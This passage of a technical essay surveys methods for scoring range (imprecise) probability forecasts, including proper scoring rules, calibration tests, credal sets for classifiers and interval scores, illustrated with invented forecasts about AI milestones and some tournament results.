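The method drops the assumption that a score is one number, which has awkward consequences. The forecaster must refuse even a tiny increase in the first loss in return for a large reduction in the second. Nobody can pay her in money on those terms, because she would add the two payments together. Comparing forecasters is also difficult because, if E happens, someone who gave a lower bound of 0.21 beats someone who gave 0.20, whatever their upper bounds were. The incentive depends on her using the worst-case rule. Under E-admissibility, she could report any number from 0.2 to 0.6 as her lower bound. Konek raises the practical objection that standard software trains a neural network by calculating the gradient of its loss, which requires the loss to be a single number.

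### Asking for every acceptable point forecast

A simpler method is to ask forecasters for the prices at which they would buy and sell tickets on E. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), explain why this fails when the opponent already knows the outcome. A forecaster who buys at 0.20 and sells at 0.60 will lose 0.20 if E doesn't happen and 0.40 if it does, because the opponent will choose the winning side. She is safe only if she buys at 0 and sells at 1, which is the vacuous range. Questions about AI systems could easily attract such opponents, since a company's staff may know its test results before anyone else.

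Schervish and colleagues instead keep an ordinary strictly proper rule for point forecasts and ask which point forecasts the forecaster finds acceptable. The answer depends on how she makes decisions.

Under E-admissibility, she accepts exactly the probabilities for E in her credal set, because each distribution in the set makes its own probability for E the single best point forecast. If she is undecided between only 0.2 and 0.6, she accepts only those two forecasts.

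Under maximality, she also accepts everything in between. Take 0.4 as an example. A lower report has a higher expected loss if the probability is 0.6, and a higher report has a higher expected loss if it is 0.2, so no rival beats 0.4 under both distributions. But 0.6 beats 0.7 under both, so she rejects 0.7. Maximality therefore recovers the two ends of her range and fills any gap between them. (The technical name for the filled set is the closed convex hull.)

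Under the worst-case rule, she accepts only one forecast. With the Brier score and a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for E, that forecast is 0.5, which loses 0.25 whatever happens. If her range were 0.1 to 0.3, she would report 0.3, the value in that range closest to 0.5. The answer also depends on the scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper rule, under which a forecast of q loses 1 − 3q² + 2q³ if the event happens and 2q³ if it does not. With the range of 0.2 to 0.6, she would then report about 0.577 instead of 0.5, although her opinion hasn't changed.

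Schervish and colleagues show that filling the gap can cause problems when there are two events, although Singh and colleagues treat a set and its filled version as equivalent. Suppose two experts agree that the events are independent. One gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so the probability of both is 0.08. The other gives them 0.6 and 0.8, so the probability of both is 0.48. An equal mixture of the two opinions gives each event a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.28, but independence would require 0.25. The filled set therefore contains an opinion that contradicts the experts' shared belief in independence, and only E-admissibility leaves that opinion out.

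The method extends to whole distributions of dates by asking for the probability of a pass by each deadline and adding up the scores, but the worst-case rule can then give strange results. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether the first pass will come by the end of 2028, from 2029 through 2035, or later or never. If the Brier score applies to the two deadlines, the rule has her give a probability of 0.5 to a pass by each, which leaves nothing for the years between. If it applies to the three periods separately, she gives each of them one third. If 2028 then ends without a pass, her deadline forecasts commit her to certainty that no system will pass by the end of 2035, although she began with no opinion.

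The method avoids the impossibility theorems because it never scores a range. The results describe which point forecasts a forecaster would accept, but a platform still has to find out what they are. If it asks for one number, it learns only one of them, and if it asks for the whole list, the score gives her no reason to make the list complete. The platform must also know her decision rule, because a reply of 0.5 could come from a forecaster who is certain of that probability or from one who knows nothing and follows the worst-case rule.

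### Penalties for bad bets and missed bets

Epidemic forecasters already use a score for intervals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a research team called the Delphi group collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths for America's public health agency. Konek explains that by November 2021 the group was building its combined forecast from the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval.

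This score works for intervals on quantities, but not for probability ranges on E. With the outcome coded as 1 or 0, the range 0.2 to 0.6 loses 0.4 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.4 if E happens and 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.4 if it doesn't. The vacuous range, 0 to 1, loses 1 either way, so it dominates the narrower range.

Konek uses bets to build scores for probability ranges. A forecaster would accept the bets that have no expected loss under any distribution in her credal set. Once the outcome is known, she may have accepted bets that lost or turned down bets that would have paid. Konek's score adds up both kinds of error, with larger penalties for larger losses and larger missed gains.

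A simple version uses only tickets on E, at every price r from 0 to 1. A forecaster with the range l to u buys at prices up to l and sells at prices of u or more. If E happens, she loses 1 − r on each ticket she sold and misses a gain of 1 − r on each ticket she didn't buy. Adding these up over all prices gives the first row of the table, and the same calculation for "not E" gives the second.

| Outcome | Cost of losing bets | Cost of missed bets |
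|---|---|---|
| E happens | (1 − u)²/2 | (1 − l)²/2 |
| E does not happen | l²/2 | u²/2 |

If losing bets and missed bets count equally, the total is the average of the Brier scores at the two ends of the range, so the point forecast 0.4 dominates 0.2 to 0.6, as before. If a losing bet counts twice as much as a missed one, a forecaster whose single probability for E is 0.4 does best to report 0.25 to 0.57. She reports a range because she wants to avoid bets that are only slightly favourable. Her odds on E are 2:3, and the range runs from half those odds (1:3) to double them (4:3). If losing bets count about 2.45 times as much as missed ones, 0.2 to 0.6 is the best report for someone whose probability is 0.38, so no other report dominates it.

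Konek proves several results about the general version, which covers every possible bet. When penalties are proportional to the money lost or missed, and both errors count equally, a forecaster with precise probabilities has a lower expected loss from reporting them honestly than from giving any other report, including an imprecise one. Konek also derives a test for whether some small change to a report would reduce its loss in every outcome, and uses it to show that, with three outcomes and a heavier penalty for losing bets, every incoherent report has a higher loss in every outcome than some other report.

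It is harder to find, for any coherent credal set, a score under which no rival dominates that set but every incoherent report is dominated. For three outcomes, Konek gives a method of constructing penalties that protect a chosen set from domination, which he calls "lamentably baroque". His argument that incoherent reports are dominated under these penalties depends on two conjectures he doesn't prove. He also leaves open how to extend the construction beyond three outcomes and which scores of this kind are reasonable.

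Konek gives up the requirement that a score always reward honest reports, and he doesn't see this as much of a loss. He quotes the philosopher William James, who thought that people could be too afraid of believing something false. A forecaster with that fear will give very wide ranges, and a score that pushes her to narrow them may produce more useful forecasts. Public health officials might instead want a score that encourages caution.

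That argument is reasonable if the reader only wants a useful forecast, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how good the forecaster's evidence is. In the version with tickets, the width of the report comes from the penalties the scorer chose. When losing bets count double, any report that is best under some distribution has an upper bound with exactly four times the odds of its lower bound. A forecaster who is certain that the probability is 0.4 might report 0.25 to 0.57, and so might one whose honest range is 0.2 to 0.6.

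### Scoring the action that a range recommends

Fröhlich and Williamson think earlier attempts failed because they judged forecasts without reference to a decision or to a model of how the data arise. In their method, a person with a known set of options and losses uses the worst-case rule to choose an action based on the forecast. The forecast's score is the loss from that action.

The government's choice about an AI inspectorate shows how this works. Subtracting the invented payoffs from 100 turns them into losses. The small pilot loses 60 whether or not E happens, waiting loses 80 if E happens and 40 if it doesn't, and the full inspectorate loses 0 if E happens and 100 if it doesn't. The voluntary code is never the best choice here. A forecast of 0.2 to 0.6 leads the government to choose the pilot, so the forecast's score is 60.

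Comparing forecasts also requires a *data model*, the set of distributions that could produce the outcomes. Each forecast is judged by its highest expected loss over those distributions. If they give E probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6, the highest expected loss is 60 for the pilot, 64 for waiting and 80 for the inspectorate. The range forecast leads the government to choose the pilot, while every point forecast leads it to wait or set up the inspectorate, so the range scores better than any point forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that such cases exist whenever there are at least three possible actions.

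They also prove that reporting the data model's own set of distributions, the honest set, never scores worse than reporting anything else, though other reports can tie with it. In the government's case, any range with a lower end below 0.4 and an upper end above 0.5 leads to the pilot, so even the vacuous range scores 60. For every set of losses, there is some data model under which a point forecast scores as well as the honest set. The honest set has an advantage when nobody knows in advance how readers will use the forecast, because for any report not equivalent to it, there is some decision where the honest set scores strictly better.

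#### The best score without calibration

Fröhlich and Williamson call a forecast calibrated if the loss it predicts matches the worst average loss its users can incur under the data model. They compare the forecaster to an insurer, who should charge enough to cover the claims but no more. They prove that the forecast with the best score can be miscalibrated when the data come from several sources.

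An invented example shows why. A forecaster answers many questions about AI tests. The questions are of two types, which she can tell apart. Half of the "open" questions turn out yes, while the "long shots" rarely do. The questions come from one of two sources, but she doesn't know which.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of open questions | 90% | 10% |
| Share of long shots | 10% | 90% |
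| Long shots that happen | 10% | 20% |

Her score is her average Brier loss on whichever source gives the higher loss. Her best forecasts are 0.5 for open questions and 0.1 for long shots, which give an average loss of 0.234 on source A and 0.178 on source B. Her score is therefore her loss on source A, and 0.1 is the best forecast for long shots because they happen 10% of the time there. Saying 0.2 for long shots would raise her loss on source A to 0.235.

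If the questions come from source B, long shots happen twice as often as she says. Her forecast implies an average loss of 0.09 on them, but the actual loss is 0.17. A range of 0.1 to 0.2 for long shots would avoid understating the loss. Under the worst-case rule, a user treats that range as 0.2 and expects to lose at most 0.16 on average, which is correct for source B and too pessimistic for source A. But the range scores 0.235, slightly worse than the point forecast, so the forecaster has to choose between getting the best score and honestly warning users how large their losses could be.

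#### Experiments with fifty states

Fröhlich and Williamson looked for the same conflict in real data. In their largest experiment, they used America's national household survey to predict whether a person had a job, and treated each of the 50 states as a separate source. Their imprecise forecast was the set of predictions from 50 simple models, each trained on one state. They compared this forecast with one model trained on all the data, and with models trained to do as well as possible in the state where they performed worst.

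They tested the forecasts on four decisions, which differed in the penalty for a false "has a job" relative to a false "has no job". The table gives the average loss in the worst state on data not used to train the models. The third row uses the model trained for each decision's relative penalty.

| Forecast | Costs 0.1 and 0.9 | Costs 0.3 and 0.7 | Costs 0.7 and 0.3 | Costs 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
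| Set of 50 predictions | 0.050 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.061 |
| One model, all data | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| Worst-state model for this decision | 0.046 | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.058 |

The imprecise forecast had the worst score of the seven forecasts in three of the four decisions. But it almost never underestimated the loss, while the others sometimes underestimated it badly. Fröhlich and Williamson also ran experiments on heart disease and on spotting earrings in photographs, and in some cases the imprecise forecast had the best score on new data. They present these results as examples of what can happen, so the results don't show how often imprecise forecasts do better or worse.

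The method is much less useful for E. The 50 states are like a series of coins with different biases, while E is closer to a single coin of unknown bias. If E has one true but unknown probability, the best forecast in this theory is that probability, and forecasters aren't rewarded for giving a range to express their ignorance. Fröhlich and Williamson acknowledge that they haven't concentrated on this kind of uncertainty. To score "0.2 to 0.6" by their method, someone would first have to decide which probabilities for E belong in the data model, which is what forecasters disagree about.

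### Drawing the decision-maker's weights at random

Singh and colleagues also tie the score to a decision, but they let the decision-maker choose how to combine the probabilities in a range, for example by averaging them or by considering only the worst case. She tells the forecaster her rule in advance and pays him a fixed fee plus a share of what she gains by acting on his forecast.

If the forecaster knows the decision-maker's rule exactly, he has no need to report his whole range. If the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, for example, any range with the same midpoint earns the same score. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one option above another whenever the first is better under every distribution.

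Their solution is to draw the rule at random after the forecaster has reported, having told him only how likely each rule is. With the Brier score, this works as follows. The forecaster reports a range from a to b. The decision-maker then draws a weight w, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and scores the point forecast

q = (1 − w)a + wb.

Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster uses the same weight on his own range. When the decision-maker draws w, he therefore judges his score as if the probability of E were

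p = (1 − w) × 0.2 + w × 0.6.

His expected loss for that draw is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Averaged over all the draws, the first term is 0.227 and doesn't depend on his report. If his lower bound is off by d and his upper bound by e, the second term averages

(d² + de + e²)/3,

which is zero only if both bounds are honest. So he does best to report 0.2 to 0.6, and the score is strictly proper.

The method requires a decision with exactly one best action at each probability. The Brier score meets this condition because the best report always equals the probability. The government's decision fails it because waiting and the inspectorate are equally good at a probability of 3/7. Any decision with finitely many options has a tie like this, unless one option is best at every probability, in which case the forecast makes no difference.

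#### Whose weights are they?

In the calculation, the forecaster's probability for E changes with the draw, from 0.2 when w is 0 to 0.6 when w is 1. But the draw has nothing to do with E, so the probability of E is the same for every value of w.

Suppose he keeps to this and considers one distribution at a time. If it gives E the probability p, his honest range has an expected loss of

p(1 − p) + (0.4 − p)² + 0.013.

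The last term arises because the random weight moves the scored forecast around its average of 0.4. Reporting 0.4 as a point forecast removes only that term, so it has a lower expected loss than the honest range under every distribution in his credal set. The table compares the two ways of judging a report, using p = 0.4 for the second.

| Report | Expected loss if he adopts the drawn weights | Expected loss if E has probability 0.4 for every draw |
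|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.227 | 0.253 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.243 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.267 | 0.333 |

So the forecaster does have to adopt weights that an imprecise forecaster rejects. If he put fixed weights on the probabilities in his range, he would have a single probability, such as 0.4, and would report that. The range is his best report only if his weights change with a random draw he knows to be irrelevant. Under E-admissibility, maximality and the worst-case rule, he should not report 0.2 to 0.6. The earlier theorems would lead us to expect this, because averaging over the draws produces an ordinary continuous score.

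Singh and colleagues argue that a forecaster with a credal set can't settle his own indecision, so the decision-maker has to help him by sharing her preferences. That makes sense for an adviser who wants to judge his report exactly as his client would, but less sense for a stranger who wants to win a forecasting contest. An adviser that cooperative also has little reason to misreport, even without a score.

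### Could a forecasting platform run them?

A platform usually has many users whose decision rules it doesn't know, and readers who will use the forecasts for different purposes. The last column of the table applies under those conditions.

| Method | Who must know what | What it elicits | Could a platform run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane | The scorer must know that forecasters follow the worst-case rule and never trade one loss for the other | Both bounds for one event | It could rank users, but upper bounds would count only when lower bounds tie. It couldn't pay them properly |
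| Schervish and colleagues | The scorer must know each forecaster's decision rule | The credal set, its filled version or one point, depending on that rule | Yes, if it asks for the list of acceptable forecasts as an unscored extra |
| Konek | Forecasters must know the penalties for losing and missed bets | A range whose width depends partly or wholly on the penalties | Yes for single events, if readers don't treat width as a measure of evidence |
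| Fröhlich and Williamson | The scorer must know the decision, its losses and the possible sources of the data | A forecast that leads to a good action, which may be a single point | Only for large groups of similar questions with an agreed use |
| Singh and colleagues | Forecasters must know how the decision-maker draws her weights, but not the result | The whole range, if forecasters adopt the drawn weights | The software would be easy to write, but users who want the best score would report points |

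## What can a track record of many ranges show?

One outcome can't contradict a range of 0.2 to 0.6, but many outcomes together can. If a forecaster gives that range to each of a hundred events and ninety of them happen, her ranges were probably too low. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of ranges *imprecisely calibrated* if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. For ten events at 0.2 to 0.6, the sums are 2 and 6, so the ranges are imprecisely calibrated if two to six of the events happen.

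The definition suits a reader who cares equally about each event. Suppose a company must spend £1 million on new safeguards for each of the ten events that happens. If the ranges are imprecisely calibrated, the company will spend between £2 million and £6 million, whichever events happen. If some events cost more than others, the forecaster has to meet the definition separately for each group of events with the same cost.

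### How often do bad ranges pass?

The table shows the chance of passing for a forecaster who gives every event the range 0.2 to 0.6. It assumes the events are independent, so that learning the result of one would not change the probability of another.

| Actual probability of each event | Chance of passing with 10 events | Chance of passing with 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | over 99% |
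| 0.6 | 62% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 2% |

Ten events are too few to show reliably that a forecaster's ranges are wrong. If every event has a probability of 0.7, well above her upper bound, she still passes about a third of the time. With a hundred events, she almost always fails.

In the middle row, the probability of 0.6 is inside the range, yet the forecaster fails nearly half the time, and a longer record doesn't help her. The definition makes no allowance for luck, so when the true probability is at the edge of the range, the count is about as likely to fall outside as inside. A fairer test would fail her for a high count only if that count would be unlikely even at her upper bound. To keep the chance of wrongly failing her to at most 5%, the test would fail her if 69 or more of 100 events happened, or 9 or more of 10. The forecaster whose events have a probability of 0.7 would then fail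 63% of the time with 100 events but only 15% of the time with 10. Höltgen suggests a similar allowance for point forecasts, a margin on either side that can shrink as the number of events grows.

Adding up all the forecasts can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to 0.8 to ten events, none of which happens, and 0.1 to 0.3 to another ten, of which eight happen. Her bounds add up to 7 and 11, and eight events happened, so she passes even though her forecasts were almost exactly the wrong way round. Checking groups of events separately, such as those with similar ranges or those on one subject, can expose these errors. Whoever runs the check has to choose the groups before the results are in, because a critic with enough groups to choose from can always find one that fails.

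### AI milestones are not independent

Events in AI share causes. A new training method, a chip shortage or a change in the law could speed up or delay dozens of milestones together. A hundred results would then carry much less information than the table implies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives each of a hundred milestones a range of 0.2 to 0.6, and passes if between 20 and 60 of them are reached. Each milestone has a probability of 0.8 if progress continues and 0.2 if it stalls, and the two cases are equally likely. Each milestone then has an overall probability of 0.5, which is inside her range. If the milestones were independent, she would pass 98% of the time. But they all depend on whether progress continues, so she passes only about 27% of the time. If progress continues, around eighty milestones are reached and she almost certainly fails. A shared cause can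 also help a bad forecaster pass. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.5, each milestone has an overall probability of 0.7, which is outside her range, but she passes 49% of the time, compared with 2% if the milestones were independent.

A standard formula gives a sense of the scale. If every pair of n events has a correlation of ρ, their total varies as much as the total of a smaller number of independent events would, when both are expressed as shares. That smaller number is

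n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A hundred events with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair provide about as much evidence as nine independent events. A forecaster who has been right about a hundred AI milestones in one period of fast progress may have shown little more than that she expected fast progress. Her record would mean more if it covered several periods, or subjects that don't depend on the same few AI models.

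### Width has to be reported with the result

Höltgen notes that the vacuous range of 0 to 1 always passes, because its lower bounds add up to 0 and its upper bounds to the number of events, and no count can fall outside those limits. A forecaster can exploit this by being vague about only some events. Suppose she gives ten events a range of 0.2 to 0.6 and adds vacuous ranges for five far-fetched ones. Her lower bounds then add up to 2 and her upper bounds to 11, so she passes even if all of the first ten events happen, provided that no more than one of the far-fetched events does.

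Anyone who publishes a calibration result should therefore include the average width of the ranges, and exclude vacuous ranges or report them separately. If two forecasters both pass a calibration test on the same events, with average widths of 0.4 and 0.15, the one with the narrower ranges has told readers more. If the narrower ranges fail and the wider ones pass, no neutral way exists to rank the two forecasters. Fröhlich and Williamson found a related conflict, in which the forecast with the best score was not the calibrated one.

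Calibration alone is a poor way to rank forecasters, even when they give single numbers. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) consider yes-or-no decisions in which a false alarm and a missed event cause different losses. They prove that the usual measures of calibration error don't rank forecasters by how well their users fare, whatever weights are given to the possible splits of loss between the two errors. The Brier score does, if every split gets equal weight.

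A forecaster can also build a good calibration record by tracking her past errors, without knowing anything about her subject. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) studies a game in which an opponent chooses the outcomes to make her miscalibrated. If she uses her past errors and chooses her forecasts partly at random, her calibration error can shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts. If she may instead state a narrow range and be scored on whichever end is closer to the outcome, the error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of forecasts, and she no longer needs to randomise. After 10,000 forecasts, the error would be roughly 1 in 100 with the first method and 1 in 10,000 with the second. These methods require each outcome to arrive before the next forecast, so they would be hard to use on milestones that take years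 to settle.

### Testing the ranges of image classifiers

Machine learning researchers can test credal sets far more thoroughly than anyone can test forecasts about AI, because they have thousands of similar cases. A common method is to train the same kind of image classifier about ten times. For each image, every copy gives a probability for each label, such as "cat" or "dog", and the copies' probabilities, with everything between them, form a credal set.

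For some collections of images, many people have labelled each picture. If 70% of them say "cat" and 30% say "dog", researchers treat those shares as the true probabilities and check whether the credal set contains them. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) reports *coverage*, the share of images whose credal set contains these probabilities, and *efficiency*, which is one minus the average width of the ranges.

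The results can be very poor. The table uses figures from *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for such methods. Each cell gives the coverage, then the average width.

| Image collection | Credal ensembling | Credal relative likelihood | Credal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone (3 labels) | 3.1%, 0.12 | 3.5%, 0.16 | 2.3%, 0.14 |
| QualityMRI (2 labels) | 26.7%, 0.13 | 83.3%, 0.67 | 23.3%, 0.13 |
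| Synthetic (6 labels) | 23.0%, 0.12 | 4.9%, 0.09 | 21.3%, 0.12 |

The only high figure comes from about 60 test images, and its ranges are two thirds as wide as the vacuous range. The other ranges are too narrow to cover the classifiers' errors. On QualityMRI, for example, the average prediction of the credal ensembling models is about 0.17 away from the true probability, but their ranges are 0.13 wide. Ten copies of one classifier, trained on the same data, tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is a poor measure of how far off they are.

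Users of Hofman and colleagues' own method control how wide the sets are by setting a threshold for how well a prediction rule must fit the training data, compared with the best-fitting rule, to stay in the set. A lower threshold gives wider sets and higher coverage. At a threshold of zero, every rule stays in and the set contains every possible distribution. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) plots coverage against efficiency for a series of thresholds. Such a curve is more informative than any single coverage figure, and a forecaster could produce one by stating a narrow, a medium and a wide range for each event.

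#### When each case has only one result

Most image collections give each image a single label, just as a forecaster of E will see a single outcome, so nobody can check whether a credal set contains the true probabilities. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test the weaker condition that some way of choosing one prediction from each set would be calibrated.

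Their test first trains a small neural network to choose weights for averaging the ten predictions, which may differ from image to image. The researchers then measure the calibration error of these averages on new images. To see how large an error chance alone could cause, they draw artificial labels as if the averages were exactly right and measure the error again, repeating this 100 times. The credal sets fail the test if the real error is larger than 95% of the artificial ones. An earlier test, in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022), used the same weights for every image, and in simulations it passed too many faulty sets.

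Jürgens and colleagues applied the new test to classifiers trained on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 labels. The credal sets failed 4 of 12 tests on CIFAR-10 and 8 of 12 on CIFAR-100. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured calibration error. On CIFAR-100, the sets failed all six tests that used a measure based on squared differences, but only two of the six that used one based on the logarithmic score.

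Failing a calibration test is more informative than passing one. If no choice of predictions from the sets is calibrated, at least one set misses the true probabilities, but sets can also miss them when some choice is calibrated. Suppose a classifier is shown clear pictures of three equally common animals. If it gives each animal a probability of one third for every picture, it is calibrated, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. In the CIFAR-10 results, too, a set of networks that labelled only 51% of images correctly passed both of its tests, while others that labelled 90% correctly failed both of theirs.

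#### Guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction* guarantees how often a set of labels will contain the right one, rather than testing it. The method compares each possible label for a new case with earlier labelled cases. The label's *p-value* is roughly the share of earlier cases that fitted their own labels no better than the new case fits this one. Excluding every label with a p-value of 5% or less leaves a set that contains the right label at least 95% of the time. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn the p-values into a credal set by raising the highest to 1 and treating each one as an upper limit on its label's probability.

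For a yes-or-no event, this method always gives a range with one end at 0 or 1. For example, if "yes" fits better and "no" has a p-value of 0.3, the probability of "yes" runs from 0.7 to 1. The method could therefore never give E a range of 0.2 to 0.6.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many cases, and only if the old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their probabilities. Forecasts of AI milestones fail that condition, because the systems of 2028 will differ from those of 2023 in ways that matter to the result. A forecaster would also need at least 19 earlier cases to exclude anything at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value with n earlier cases is 1/(n + 1).

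### Scoring intervals for dates and amounts

Quantity intervals are much easier to judge, because the date or amount itself eventually becomes known. For an interval from l to u that should contain the true value x with a probability of 1 − α, the *interval score* is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from x to the nearer end, if x lies outside).

This is the Delphi group's score for epidemic forecasts. For an 80% interval (α = 0.2), the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. The table compares two invented 80% intervals for the date when an AI system first passes the test. Each date refers to the start of the year.

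| First pass | Score of 2028 to 2036 | Score of 2029 to 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 8 | 4 |
| 2034 | 8 | 14 |
| 2038 | 28 | 54 |

The narrower interval scores better if it contains the date and worse if it doesn't. A fifty-year interval would almost never miss, but its author would take a penalty of 50 every time, so vagueness brings no advantage.

The score is proper because it combines two *quantile losses*. The quantile at level τ is the value that a quantity has probability τ of falling below, and the ends of an 80% interval are the 10% and 90% quantiles. If a forecaster reports q as her quantile at level τ, she loses τ(x − q) when the outcome x is above q and (1 − τ)(q − x) when it is below. For an interval from 2028 to 2036 and a first pass in 2038, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 at the lower end and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the upper end. Multiplying their sum, 2.8, by 2/α = 10 gives the interval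 score of 28.

To see why honesty pays, let F(q) be the forecaster's probability that the true value is below q. Moving her report up by a small amount costs her 1 − τ per unit if the true value is below q, and saves her τ per unit if it is above. On average the move costs

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

She should therefore raise q as long as F(q) is less than τ and stop where they are equal, which is her honest quantile.

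The impossibility theorems don't apply when each end of the interval is a quantile of one probability distribution, because each end gets its own loss. They do apply when the forecaster has a credal set. If one of her distributions reaches 10% in 2027 and another in 2029, the lower end is itself a range of dates, and no single score gives her an incentive to report the whole range.

A record of many intervals also allows a simple check of coverage, since about 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true value, but luck affects this check too. Even if each interval has exactly an 80% chance of containing the true value and the quantities are independent, six or fewer out of ten will contain it about 12% of the time.

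### Dates that have not yet arrived

Many forecasts about AI concern milestones that may not be reached for decades. Scoring only the milestones that have already been reached favours forecasters who expect everything early. If three of ten have been reached, the score includes the three for which early dates were most accurate and leaves out the other seven.

A better method counts any date later than today as today, whether it is an end of an interval or the still unknown date of the event. Suppose it is the start of 2030 and no system has passed the test. The interval from 2028 to 2036 then counts as 2028 to 2030 and scores 2. An interval from 2027 to 2029 also has a width of 2, but it scores 12 because it has already missed by a year, and its score will rise by 10 for each further year without a pass. Honest reports remain among the best under this score, as long as nobody chooses the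 assessment date based on the results. Any part of an interval after that date can't be tested until later.

If a forecaster gives a whole probability curve, the scorer can apply the Brier score, where lower is better, to each deadline that has passed. Suppose an optimist about AI progress gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50 that a system will pass by the starts of 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031, and a sceptic gives 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. If no system has passed by the start of 2030, the optimist's total score is 0.23 and the sceptic's is 0.01. If a system then passes during 2030, the totals become 0.48 and 0.74. The sceptic's lead over the first three deadlines disappears at the fourth, so an early lead on a question like this means very little.

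Capping also works for measurements that become unreliable above some value. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts, from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI model can complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A scorer could treat every forecast and every result above 16 hours as 16 hours. If the result was above 16 hours, this would fairly penalise someone who was sure of 5 hours, but it couldn't distinguish between forecasts of 20 and 200 hours.

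### Does extra precision carry information?

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether the second digit of a forecast such as 0.37 is meaningless, as a defender of ranges might suspect. They sorted 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics into coarser bins, including bins that matched the verbal expressions recommended to American intelligence analysts, and replaced each forecast with a single value for its bin. This consistently reduced accuracy, and the loss did not depend on extreme forecasts, on questions with short deadlines or on the choice of scoring rule.

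If a calibrated forecaster believes p and a scorer replaces it with m, her expected Brier score rises, and so worsens, by (p − m)². When her forecasts are spread evenly across a bin of width h and m is the bin's midpoint, the average rise is h²/12. With seven equal bins, the average rise is 0.0017, on a score that would otherwise average 0.167. With three bins it is 0.0093, more than five times as much.

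Losses this small are hard to detect. With seven bins, the expected loss would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,600 independent events. The tournament had far more forecasts than that, though many of them were about the same questions. Nobody has a comparable number of settled questions about advanced AI, so a similar test probably could not show whether the second digit of an AI forecast is informative.

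The result is good evidence against rounding, at least for questions about world politics with regular news, but much weaker evidence about ranges. Friedman and colleagues replaced detail that forecasters had chosen to give with a fixed grid. Someone who reports 0.27 to 0.47 keeps the unrounded midpoint of 0.37 and adds a statement about how far the evidence settles the matter. To test ranges, researchers would need to ask people for them and then check whether the widths predict anything, such as the size of later errors.

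### Asking people for ranges

*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) reports answers from a national survey of older Americans that asked for ranges directly. Respondents gave the percentage chance that they would develop dementia or need long-term care. They then said whether the number was exact, rounded or a stand-in for a range, and those with a range gave its ends. Nearly half had an imprecise probability. That proportion fell substantially when the question about care asked them to suppose they knew whether they would have dementia.

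That drop matters more than the headline figure because it suggests that people don't use ranges merely because they dislike numbers. Many of the same people gave precise answers when asked to imagine having more information. The survey doesn't show whether their ranges were any good, and finding out would take decades of medical records.

In *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), first presented in 1989, three children's heart specialists gave nearly 1,000 probability ranges for the signs of different heart diseases, and researchers checked them against the records of 200 babies. The researchers had to convert each range into a single number to score it with the Brier score. These single numbers were generally reliable, though somewhat too extreme.

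The widths of the ranges controlled how fast the system learned from new patients. The researchers treated each range as if it summarised a number of earlier cases, with narrower ranges standing for more cases. For example, if the ends of a range lie two standard deviations from its middle, a range of 0.2 to 0.6 is worth about 23 cases and a range of 0.3 to 0.5 about 95. If eight of the next ten patients then have the sign in question, the middle of the wider range moves from 0.40 to 0.52, while that of the narrower one moves only to 0.44. A scorer can check the widths by comparing how well these revised estimates predict later patients. This is a more promising way to test width than any score based on one outcome, but it needs repeated cases of the same kind, so it suits some tests of AI systems but not questions about human extinction.

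### How have forecasts about AI turned out?

The best-documented record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament, which had 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had been settled. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute reports that subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) were about equally accurate overall.

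Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Three of the questions were about the best scores AI systems would reach on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Another was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

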